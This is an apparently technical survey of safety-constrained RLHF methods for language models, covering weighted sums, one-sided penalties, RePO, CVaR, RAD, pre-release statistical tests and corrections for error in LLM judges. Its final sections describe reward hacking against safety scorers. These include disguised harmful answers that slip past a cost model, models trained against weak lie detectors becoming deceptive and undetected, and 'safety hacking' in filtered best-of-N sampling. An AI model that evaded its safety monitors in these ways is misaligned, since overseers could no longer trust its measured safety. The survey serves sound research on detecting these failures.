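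A developer that trains with a fixed weighted sum, or any other method, can still publish a maximum harm rate and check the finished model against it. A threshold in the training code also adds little accountability if no one outside the team can interpret it, as with Safe RLHF's ceiling of −3 on a learned cost.

Ramirez and colleagues answer several objections. They agree that weights suit soft preferences and goals without a clear threshold, and that fixed weights fit standard training software and are often good enough. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, that damping adds its own settings, and that a model can meet a bound on its training data but violate it in use. They argue that these problems call for better constrained methods, and that a weighted sum only shifts the difficulty to choosing the weight and generalizes no better.

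That reply understates one advantage of a fixed weight, which can't grow out of control the way the refusal multiplier did in Han's experiments. Training with a fixed weight would have been unaffected by any part of the scoring model's overestimate of refusals that was the same for every response to a prompt. A constraint also requires a choice of threshold, and published work on language models has rarely justified its thresholds better than it could have justified a weight.

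Constraints therefore make most sense when a developer has a meaningful limit and can measure it accurately. When the score has no reliable zero, a fixed weight is easier to defend, as long as someone measures the finished model's harm rate.

### A penalty that applies only above the bound

Pandit and colleagues propose a compromise in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They keep a fixed weight, which can be called k here to distinguish it from λ and w, but apply it only when the average cost exceeds the ceiling:

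maximize over π:  E[r(x,y)] − k · max(E[c(x,y)] − d, 0)

They also subtract the usual KL penalty. The objective falls by k for each unit by which the policy's average cost exceeds d. When the average cost is at or below d, nothing is deducted for it, and making the policy safer does not raise the objective.

The advantage of this form is that k doesn't have to be exact. If k is larger than the correct multiplier λ, the penalty for exceeding the ceiling always outweighs the gain, so an ideal policy stops exactly at the ceiling. In the three-response example, λ is 2.99, and any k above that gives the constrained solution, in which the policy refuses about 16 percent of the time. An ordinary weighted sum with a weight of 10 makes it refuse half the time. If k is too small, say 2, the penalty gives the same policy as a fixed weight of 2, with an average cost of 0.43.

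Pandit and colleagues' theorem gives a weaker guarantee but doesn't involve λ. They state that if every reward is between −R and R and k is at least R/ε, the best policy under the penalty exceeds the ceiling by at most ε. They also state that this policy's average reward is at least as high as the constrained solution's. This is expected because the penalty allows the policy to exceed the ceiling.

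The constant R/ε is too small. Suppose the best policy exceeds the ceiling by more than ε. Its reward is at most R and its penalty is more than R, so its total is below 0. This would be a contradiction if the constrained solution's total were at least 0, as stated in the proof. But the constrained solution has no penalty, so its total is its average reward, which can be as low as −R.

A case with two responses shows the error. Suppose the safe response has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.15, and the ceiling is 0. Here R = 1, so for ε = 0.1 the theorem requires k = 10. Always giving the unsafe response then scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, while always giving the safe one scores −1. The best policy is therefore to always give the unsafe response, which exceeds the ceiling by 0.15, more than the theorem's bound of 0.1.

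Rewards between −R and R can differ by as much as 2R, so the penalty for exceeding the ceiling by ε has to be at least that large. The same proof works with k ≥ 2R/ε. In the example this is 20, and the unsafe response then scores −2 and loses. If the objective includes a KL penalty, k must also cover the penalty that the constrained solution pays:

k ≥ (2R + β · D_KL(π* ‖ π_ref)) / ε

where π* is the constrained solution. The correction doesn't affect the method itself, but it halves the strength of a guarantee that was already weak. In one comparison, Pandit and colleagues used a penalty of 20. If rewards run from −4 to 4, the range of the plots in which Dai and colleagues show their models' responses, the corrected theorem only ensures that the average cost is no more than 0.4 above the ceiling, even before allowing for the KL penalty. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, that rules out very little.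 The condition that k exceeds λ is much more useful, and One-Shot Safety Alignment's calculation gives an estimate of λ to compare it with.

The penalty applies only when the estimated average cost is above the ceiling. The model then trains on r − kc, and otherwise it trains on r alone. With small steps, the policy should settle where the penalty applies just often enough for its average weight to equal λ. If k = 20 and λ = 2.99, the penalty applies in about 15 percent of updates. So although k is fixed, the effective weight on the cost adapts to the ceiling.

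The switch also makes the method stricter than the formula when batches are small, because each batch gives only a rough estimate of the average cost. If the policy were exactly at the ceiling, about half the estimates would be above it, and the switch would be on too often. To avoid this, the policy has to stay below the ceiling by a margin that grows with k and with the noise in the estimates. This may help explain what Pandit and colleagues found when they varied the weight. With weights between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, remained unsafe. With a weight of 30, every response scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

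They also tested the penalty and their cost model separately, with human evaluators judging the responses:

| Cost model | Judgement | Adjusted multiplier | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Safe RLHF | Safe and helpful | 59.2% | 63.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe and helpful | 65.6% | 90.3% |

The one-sided penalty did better with either cost model, and the difference was much larger with the researchers' own. In theory, both training methods solve the same problem and should end with the same average cost. The 18-point gap in safety suggests they didn't, either because the adjusted multiplier hadn't yet enforced the ceiling or because the penalty pushed the cost well below it. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful also rose, so the penalty didn't improve safety simply by making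 the model refuse more often. To show which method enforces a bound better, the researchers would have to report how far each model's average cost ended from the ceiling.

### What developers have disclosed

The rules that large developers have described for combining the two scores are simpler. To train Llama 2 in 2023, Meta used the safety score for prompts marked as risky and for responses that the safety model rated as unsafe, and the helpfulness score for everything else.

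*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a kind of weighted sum. A language model grades each response against written rules about how to handle different requests. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI then fits a linear model to these grades, using a small set of prompts whose desired kind of response is known. It combines the result with the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness. The weights on the rules therefore come from examples of good and bad responses rather than developers' guesses. On a measure that is high only if a model is both safe and useful, a model trained this way scored 97.1, compared with a little over 91 for a baseline trained on human feedback. It also refused far fewer safe requests.

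*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes separate models for scoring helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Each general query belongs to either the safety dataset or the helpfulness dataset. If only the matching model scores the responses to each query, no one has to set a weight between the two scores. But the safety score alone doesn't reward a useful safe answer more than a bare refusal, and the helpfulness score alone doesn't detect a harmful answer to a prompt that looked harmless.

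OpenAI replaced addition with multiplication for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each response to a safety-related prompt a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and use their product as the reward:

reward = h · s

A response that fully follows the safety policy has s = 1, one with a serious violation has s = 0, and one with a minor or borderline violation falls in between. The helpfulness score also includes credit for indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative.

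Multiplying the scores prevents the failure in the three-response example, where a fixed weight could not offset a higher reward for the harmful answer. If s = 0, the product is 0 however helpful the response is. But the product sets no minimum for safety. A borderline response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets 0.45, which beats a fully safe response with h = 0.4. A safe response with no helpfulness gets 0, the same as a serious violation, so the method relies on the credit for indirect help to score a good refusal above a harmful answer.

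Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training a model either to comply fully or to refuse. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts, which seem legitimate but whose detailed answers could help someone do harm. The two models were about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts. The new model's remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The baseline was refusal training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a product works better than a weighted sum or a constraint. The product, like Llama 2's switch, acts on each response separately. None of the rules described here limits an average or adjusts a multiplier.

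## Bounds on single responses and on the worst cases

A bound on an average lets very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a ceiling of zero even though its second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation" and propose a bound that every response must meet on its own.

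In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues first aimed to maximize the average reward while keeping the cost c(x,y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the model might give. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they instead bounded the average cost, which has the same form as the average reward.

### Giving no credit for extra safety

Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost with its positive part, c⁺ = max(c, 0). A cost of 5 still counts as 5, but a cost of −10 counts as 0, so their average is 2.5 instead of −2.5. Pandit and colleagues also use a maximum in their penalty, but they apply it after averaging, so costs of −10 and 5 incur no penalty.

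RePO's main theorem states that the per-response problem is equivalent to:

minimize over π, maximize over λ ≥ 0:  −E[r(x,y)] + β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · E[c⁺(x,y)]

Since c⁺ is never negative, its average is zero only if c⁺ is zero for every response the policy could give, which is the per-response bound. If c⁺ is positive for any of those responses, the last term grows without limit as λ rises, which rules that policy out. Otherwise, the last term is zero for every λ and the original objective remains.

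This bound, like a harm-rate limit of zero, isn't strictly feasible, so the usual argument for a finite best multiplier doesn't apply. Peng and colleagues treat the multiplier λ as a penalty that only increases.

Rectifying the cost also changes how often a model refuses. In the earlier three-response example, the refusal had a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, the careful answer had a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.2, and the harmful answer had a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. Suppose a cost above 0.3 counts as unsafe. Then only the harmful answer exceeds the limit, by 0.7.

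| Training objective | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0.3 | 0.165 | 0.669 | 0.166 |
| Weight of 10 on the whole cost | 0.500 | 0.500 | under 0.001 |
| Weight of 10 on the excess over 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.879 | 0.002 |

Both large weights almost eliminate the harmful answer, but the one applied only to the excess does so without making the model refuse half the time.

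### How RePO trains

At each step, RePO samples responses to a batch of prompts and treats those with a cost above zero as unsafe. For safe responses, the update increases only the reward. For unsafe responses, it increases (r − λc)/(1 + λ), as Safe RLHF does for all responses. λ then rises in proportion to the batch's average c⁺, up to a cap.

In the Alpaca-7B experiment, λ started at 1 and was capped at 15, with a step size of 0.1. If the average c⁺ stayed at 3, λ would reach the cap in about 47 updates. After that, the weight on harm would be fixed, so the method would no longer enforce the per-response bound exactly.

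The split also only approximates the theorem's objective. RePO uses PPO with a critic that predicts the raw cost rather than c⁺. If the critic predicts a cost of 6 for a prompt, an unsafe response with a cost of 2 is better than expected, so the cost part of the update makes that response more likely. In Safe RLHF, the cost part would raise the probability of a safe response to that prompt even more, but RePO ignores the costs of safe responses. The cost part of RePO's update can therefore favor mildly harmful answers over safe ones on prompts where the model usually gives very harmful answers.

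### Results on Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B

The most direct test of whether safe responses can offset unsafe ones used prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. The model therefore already met Safe RLHF's ceiling of zero, and the constraint did not push it to become safer. At the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. A lower ceiling might have narrowed the gap, since Dai and colleagues lowered theirs to −3 after their first round.

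In the main experiment, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the two-step method described earlier. The Safe RLHF cost model scored responses to one set of test prompts. GPT-4o rated responses to a sample of those prompts and to four other prompt sets.

| Model | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
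| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, fine-tuned | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO produced the safest version of each model without reducing its average reward. RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the rectified cost, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that cost alone. RePO multiplied the reward part of the update by 0.1 or 0.05, which gives safety more weight, and no such scaling appears among the Safe RLHF settings. On Llama, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's. RePO's models also had lower average costs, so a tighter bound on the average cost might have achieved some of the same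 improvement. A cleaner test would compare the share of unsafe responses between models with equal average costs.

RePO was still far from making every response safe, according to GPT-4o's ratings. On 100 prompts about physical safety, GPT-4o judged 49 percent of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses safe, compared with 22 percent for Safe RLHF. One of these prompts asked for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque. On 40 controversial prompts, SACPO did better than RePO, at 80.5 percent compared with 67.5 percent.

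### Counting harm as yes or no

Assigning a cost of 1 to each harmful response and 0 to any other also prevents offsetting, because no response has a negative cost that could cancel a harmful one. The ceiling then limits the harm rate. In the two-prompt example, the costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 1, and the average is 0.5.

RePO's positive part reflects severity, since a response with a cost of 10 adds ten times as much to the penalty as one with a cost of 1. A yes-or-no cost ignores severity, so making a harmful response milder doesn't lower its cost if it is still harmful. The advantage of a yes-or-no cost is that people outside the development team can understand the limit and check it.

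With either cost, harm can still be concentrated in a few areas. According to *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026), most preference-based safety methods apply one safety score to everything and produce a model that looks safe on average but is less safe in a minority of harm categories. Cat-DPO gives each category its own constraint, with a safety margin that adapts during training. Hounie and colleagues set even finer limits on refusal rates, which apply to each prompt.

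### Removing unsafe responses

If a policy can assign any probabilities, the per-response problem has an exact solution. It is the best policy for reward alone, with the unsafe responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) if c(x,y) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

This requires the reference policy to have at least one safe response to every prompt. In the three-response example, with a limit of 0.3 instead of 0, the resulting policy refuses 11.9 percent of the time and gives the careful answer 88.1 percent of the time.

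A system can produce the same distribution without any safety training by repeatedly sampling from a model trained only for helpfulness and returning the first response within the limit. In the example, that model gives the harmful answer 70.5 percent of the time, so the system needs about 3.4 attempts on average.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds the strict goal into training. It shows that the original safety objective has a closed-form solution under mild assumptions and an equivalent loss for training. According to *BSO* (2026), a later paper on safety training, the method takes ordinary preference pairs with safe/unsafe labels, and whenever annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it swaps the two so that the safe response is the preferred one. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, it can also add a margin that pushes the two further apart. *BSO*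 calls the margin a heuristic, while Kim and colleagues report that it leaves the theoretical optimum unchanged. Both can be true because a term can speed up training without changing the solution.

### The average of the worst fraction

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is a compromise between bounding the average and bounding every response. At level α, it is the average cost of the worst fraction α of responses. Suppose ten responses have these costs:

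−8, −7, −6, −6, −5, −4, −3, −1, 2, 8

| Fraction counted | Costs averaged | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| All | all ten | −3 |
| Worst 50% | −4, −3, −1, 2, 8 | 0.4 |
| Worst 20% | 2, 8 | 5 |
| Worst 10% | 8 | 8 |

These responses meet a ceiling of −3 on their average cost but fail a ceiling of 0 on the average of the worst half. Unlike a bound on the overall average, a CVaR bound limits the harm rate. If the worst 20 percent of responses average at most zero, at most 20 percent of all responses can have a positive cost. Otherwise, the worst 20 percent would all have positive costs, and so their average would be positive. Safe responses can offset harmful ones only within the worst fraction.

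To train on CVaR, researchers usually rewrite it as:

CVaR_α(c) = min over η:  η + (1/α) · E[max(c − η, 0)]

At α = 0.2 and η = 2, only the cost of 8 exceeds η, by 6. The average excess over the ten responses is 0.6, which gives 2 + 0.6/0.2 = 5, as in the table. The maximum works like RePO's, except that the cut-off η depends on the data instead of being fixed at zero.

### Comparing whole distributions

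First-order stochastic dominance is stricter because it compares two policies at every level of cost. One policy dominates another in the safe direction if, for every level t, it is no more likely to produce a cost above t. With equal numbers of samples from each policy, this amounts to sorting both lists of costs and checking that the safer policy's cost is no higher at any rank.

| Policy | Costs from lowest to highest | Average |
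|---|---|---|
| Reference | −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| Trained | −8, −7, −6, −6, −5, −4, −3, −1, 2, 8 | −3 |

The trained policy's average cost is 3 lower, but the policy doesn't dominate because its cost is lower at the first nine ranks and higher at the last.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, published in March, built a training method on this idea, called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Full dominance is hard to train for, so they average the gaps in the trained policy's favor and require the result to be at least κ:

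∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, so Q(0.9) is the cost that 90 percent of responses don't exceed. In the example, the nine favorable gaps add up to 34, and dividing by ten gives 3.4. The sum excludes the unfavorable gap of 4 at the last rank.

This constraint is weaker than dominance, and even weaker than a bound on the average. The drop in average cost equals the favorable gaps minus the unfavorable ones, here 3.4 − 0.4 = 3. Any policy that lowers the average cost by κ therefore satisfies the constraint, but so can one that lowers it by less and makes the worst responses more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues correctly state that the guarantee holds in full only when the unfavorable gaps vanish, and say these gaps typically approach zero by the end of training.

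Giving higher quantiles more weight makes the method stricter about severe harm. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth gives CVaR, while linear weights rise steadily from the safest response to the most harmful. For the trained policy's ten costs, the linearly weighted average is about −0.6, between the plain average of −3 and the CVaR of 8. Weighted averages whose weights never fall as cost rises are called spectral risk measures.

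During training, RAD samples two responses per prompt, pools their costs and estimates the quantiles. Each response's score is its reward, minus a penalty for drift, plus λ times a credit for every quantile its cost doesn't exceed. If the quantiles are weighted equally, this credit depends mostly on how the response's cost ranks. A response with a cost of −20 gets little more credit than one with a cost of −10 if few responses lie between them, which limits how much very safe responses can contribute.

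### What RAD changed

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared the resulting models with Safe RLHF. They set κ to 10 and Safe RLHF's ceiling to −10, which should be comparable because the reference policy's average cost was about zero. The trained cost model scored safety on *BeaverTails* prompts. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o mini judged which of two responses was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

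| Constraint | Safe responses | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, average cost | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, near the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
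| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

Two of the seven versions of RAD produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, although the paper's summary is that RAD consistently produces more. The equal-weights version did about as well as Safe RLHF, which makes sense because its constraint is no stricter. Most versions that emphasize the worst responses improved by one to four percentage points and did modestly better on HarmBench. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation across each version's three training runs.

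The CVaR version shows the expected trade-off most clearly. Its worst responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher, so a developer who compared the two models by average cost would choose the one with the more harmful worst responses.

The training algorithms also differed, since Safe RLHF used PPO with critics and RAD used a simpler method without them. The paper describes the cost model as learning only from comparisons, so the percentages are more useful for comparing models than for estimating true harm rates.

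### One model for several levels of caution

A method based on CVaR usually needs a separate training run for each α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) trained one model that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose the level of caution when using the model. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. These adjustments add about 1 percent to the parameters of the smallest model tested.

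The study has no separate cost or bound. It maximizes the average of the lowest fraction α of rewards, after subtracting the penalty for drift. On the safety task, the reward is the negated harm cost, so it doesn't favor a helpful answer over a refusal. The method takes the worst fraction separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a low cost on one prompt can still offset a high cost on another. If a model always gives a cost of −10 on one prompt and 5 on another, its score is the same as under a plain average.

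To test the method, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt and averaged the lowest scores, 13 of them at α = 0.2. The table gives scores for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on the safety task, where higher is safer.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained for the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

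Training for the worst tenth raised the score of the worst responses by almost 3 points compared with training for the worst 90 percent. It also did better on the worst 80 percent, where the model trained for the worst 90 percent should have had the advantage. That model probably hadn't reached its optimum, so part of the gap may come from training difficulties.

The results for larger models shouldn't count as independent confirmation until someone explains a pattern in them. Among policies trained for one fixed α, in all 20 reported results on this task, Pythia-2.8B scored exactly 0.05 higher than Pythia-70M, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Scores varied by about 0.2 between training runs, so separate experiments would be very unlikely to differ by such constant amounts. The pattern also lowers confidence in the study's other figures.

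Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted way to choose α. Studies of energy systems often use values between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the worst 1% of 64 responses is less than one response, so estimating the worst cases takes far more samples than estimating an average.

### What stricter bounds cost

Training alone can't make a language model meet a safety bound on every response if even one possible response violates it. The model's output layer gives every token a positive probability, so it always has some chance of producing that response. If a harmful response comes up once in a million requests, a service that handles 100 million requests a day will produce about 100 a day. Discarding unlikely tokens or filtering the output can reduce this to zero, as measured by the cost model. A developer can instead set a very low harm rate as the limit, which a model can meet and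 testers can estimate.

Pandit and colleagues give a further reason for bounding the average. They argue that enforcing safety on each response requires a worst-case constraint over everything the model could write, which leads to "brittle" optimization of the largest violation. This is a good argument against training on the single most harmful response, but it applies less to RePO, which averages all the positive costs, and to CVaR when α is not too small.

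The more practical worry is that a per-response bound can make the model refuse more often, because the exact border between safe and unsafe matters far more. In the three-response example, suppose the limit falls from 0.3 to 0.1, so the careful answer, which has a cost of 0.2, now counts as unsafe. The model then refuses half the time under a bound on the average, but always refuses under a per-response bound. A cost model that wrongly flags harmless answers has the same effect, since one false flag rules out a response however safe the others are.

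Whether this happens in practice is largely unmeasured. All the test prompts in the RePO study were unsafe or controversial, so its higher average reward doesn't show how the models respond to harmless questions. Liu and colleagues report no separate measure of helpfulness for their safety task. In the RAD study, the reward model preferred Safe RLHF's responses to those of the CVaR, linear and 90th-percentile versions. The other four versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

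SafeDPO reports a trade-off most plainly. Kim and colleagues describe its helpfulness as competitive and say the method works with models of up to 13 billion parameters. But their conference slides summarize the results as nearly 100 percent safety "at the cost of conservativeness", and list XSTest, whose prompts are harmless but sound alarming, among the evaluations. Running the RePO and RAD models on the same prompts, and comparing refusals between models with equal harm rates, would show how much of their extra safety comes from refusing more often.

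## When the score meets the bound and the model is still unsafe

A model can finish training with its average cost below the ceiling and still be unsafe. The responses tested may have had unusually low costs by chance, the cost model may have scored harmful responses as safe, or users may send prompts unlike those in the test. A larger test sample makes only the first of these problems less likely.

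### A statistical test before release

Training adjusts a policy many times using estimates from the same set of prompts, so a low average cost on those prompts can overstate how safe the policy is on others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* proposes a method, HC-RLHF, that adds a test on prompts kept out of training:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
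2. Train a candidate model on the training set, using a stricter ceiling than the one the developer wants to guarantee.
3. Sample the candidate's responses to the test prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is at or below the ceiling d, release the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

If n test responses have an average cost of c̄ and a standard deviation of s, the upper bound is:

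c̄ + t · s/√n

The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ, the developer's limit on the chance of wrongly accepting a model. At δ = 0.1 and a large n, t is about 1.28. Suppose the ceiling is 0, s is 6 and the candidate's average cost is −0.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is 0.12 above the average, at −0.38, so the candidate passes. With 100 prompts, the bound is 0.77 above the average, at 0.27, so the same candidate fails.

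The stricter training ceiling makes a pass more likely. Training keeps c̄ + K·s at or below d, where K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n and B is the number of responses in a training batch. If B is 64 in the same example, the margin is about 4.1, so the training target is an average cost near −4.1, although −0.12 would be enough to pass the test.

In one experiment, the researchers ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with a ceiling of 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 models passed the test and met the ceiling on a large separate set of prompts. If the runs were independent, the failure rate is below about 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is just enough to support the promised limit of 10 percent. But because every model passed, the experiment didn't show that the test can reject an unsafe one.

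In another experiment, they trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 examples, kept 4,000 for the test and tried ceilings of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They did only one run per ceiling. Safe RLHF also had no extra margin in training, so giving it a lower ceiling might have let it meet those two as well.

### What passing the test means

HC-RLHF guarantees that the chance of releasing a model whose average learned cost exceeds the ceiling is at most δ, for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. The proof also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples.

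The guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular model it releases. If training always produced unsafe candidates, the test would pass up to 10 percent of them, and every released model would be unsafe. Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee. A developer who retrains after each failure and tests five unsafe candidates on fresh prompts could have a 41 percent chance of releasing one. Using δ = 0.02 for each of the five tests keeps that chance at or below 10 percent.

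A more basic limitation is that the guarantee applies to the learned cost. The cost model learned only from comparisons, without the safe/unsafe labels used in Safe RLHF, so its zero point is arbitrary. The published algorithm also compares the upper bound with 0 regardless of the ceiling, although the method's definitions require subtracting the ceiling first.

### Bounding the harm rate with human labels

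A developer can avoid the problem of the arbitrary zero by having people label the test responses as harmful or not. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 1 percent, and people label one response to each of 1,000 test prompts. The exact binomial method, known as Clopper-Pearson, gives these upper bounds at 95 percent confidence:

| Harmful responses found | Observed rate | Upper bound on the true rate |
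|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

The model passes only if people find four or fewer harmful responses. If they find none among n labeled responses, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, so showing that harm occurs less than once in 10,000 responses takes about 30,000 labels.

### From a measured harm rate to a true one

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use a classifier or another language model as the judge. Suppose the true harm rate is h, and the judge flags a share q of harmful responses and a share f of harmless ones. The measured rate m is then:

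m = q·h + f·(1 − h)

Solving for h gives the true rate:

h = (m − f)/(q − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests. The next table shows how much the measured rate can differ from the true rate for two judges. Judge A flags 80 percent of harmful responses and 5 percent of harmless ones, while Judge B flags 50 percent and 0.5 percent.

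| True harm rate | Measured by judge A | Measured by judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| 40% | 35.0% | 20.3% |

Under a limit of 3 percent, judge A would reject a model that never causes harm, while judge B would accept one with a true harm rate of 4 percent. Which kind of error matters more depends on how common harm is. When harm is rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than missed harms.

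The correction also depends on q and f, which the developer must estimate from human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates when testing whether the harm rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 2 percent and people label 1,000 of a model's responses, finding 10 harmful. The judge flags 8 of those 10 and about 5 percent of the rest, and then rates 10,000 new responses. Under the paper's formula, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 5.2 percent of the new responses. If the model's true harm rate is 1 percent, the judge would typically flag 5.75 percent, and the model would fail despite being under the limit.

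Yet this model passes on the human labels alone, because 10 harmful responses in 1,000 put the upper bound at 1.69 percent. The judge adds nothing because its false alarms are too common relative to the harmful responses. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge improves on human labels alone. A judge that flagged 95 percent of harmful responses and 0.2 percent of harmless ones would meet it here. In their experiments with Alpaca-7B on Safe RLHF data, adding a judge helped considerably when the judge was reliable.

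### How training makes the scorer's errors worse

The correction assumes that q and f stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if harm becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's error rates don't change. But those rates can differ between models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two judges separated correct from incorrect answers to biology questions. The share of correct answers one judge accepted exceeded the share of incorrect answers it accepted by 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Fiedler also found a case in which applying one model's correction to both models reversed which one appeared more accurate.

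Safety training changes the mix of harmful responses a model produces. It reduces those the cost model detects, so those the cost model misses make up a growing share of what remains. The missed responses can also become more frequent overall, because lowering the probability of detected harmful responses raises the probability of others.

The earlier example with three responses can show this. Suppose the harmful answer has a plain version, to which the cost model gives a cost of 1, and a disguised version, to which it gives the careful answer's cost of 0.2. Both have a reward of 3. The policy trains with β = 1 and a ceiling of 0.3 on the average learned cost:

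| Response | Learned cost | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 33.3% | 13.0% |
| Careful answer | 0.2 | 33.3% | 56.0% |
| Plain harmful answer | 1 | 30.0% | 15.8% |
| Disguised harmful answer | 0.2 | 3.3% | 15.2% |

The trained policy meets the ceiling exactly, but 31 percent of its responses are harmful. The cost model missed one in ten harmful responses before training and misses almost half afterward. A developer who used the old error rate to correct the measured rate of 15.8 percent would estimate 17.5 percent, far below the true 31 percent.

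Training without a constraint would raise the share of disguised answers to 7.1 percent, so some of the rise comes from pursuing reward. Adding the constraint more than doubles that share. With a weaker KL penalty of β = 0.1, almost every response would be harmful and about seven in eight would be disguised, but the average learned cost would still be 0.3.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports a similar effect in real training. When the detector caught roughly 70 percent of deceptive responses, a weak KL penalty led to models whose responses were mostly deceptive and undetected. A stronger penalty reduced deception toward zero. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90 percent.

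### Searching for high rewards behind a safety filter

Selecting among many responses can have the same effect without any training. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied a system that samples N responses, discards those a safety filter rejects and returns the remaining one with the highest reward. They call it safety hacking when the returned response passes the filter but is unsafe.

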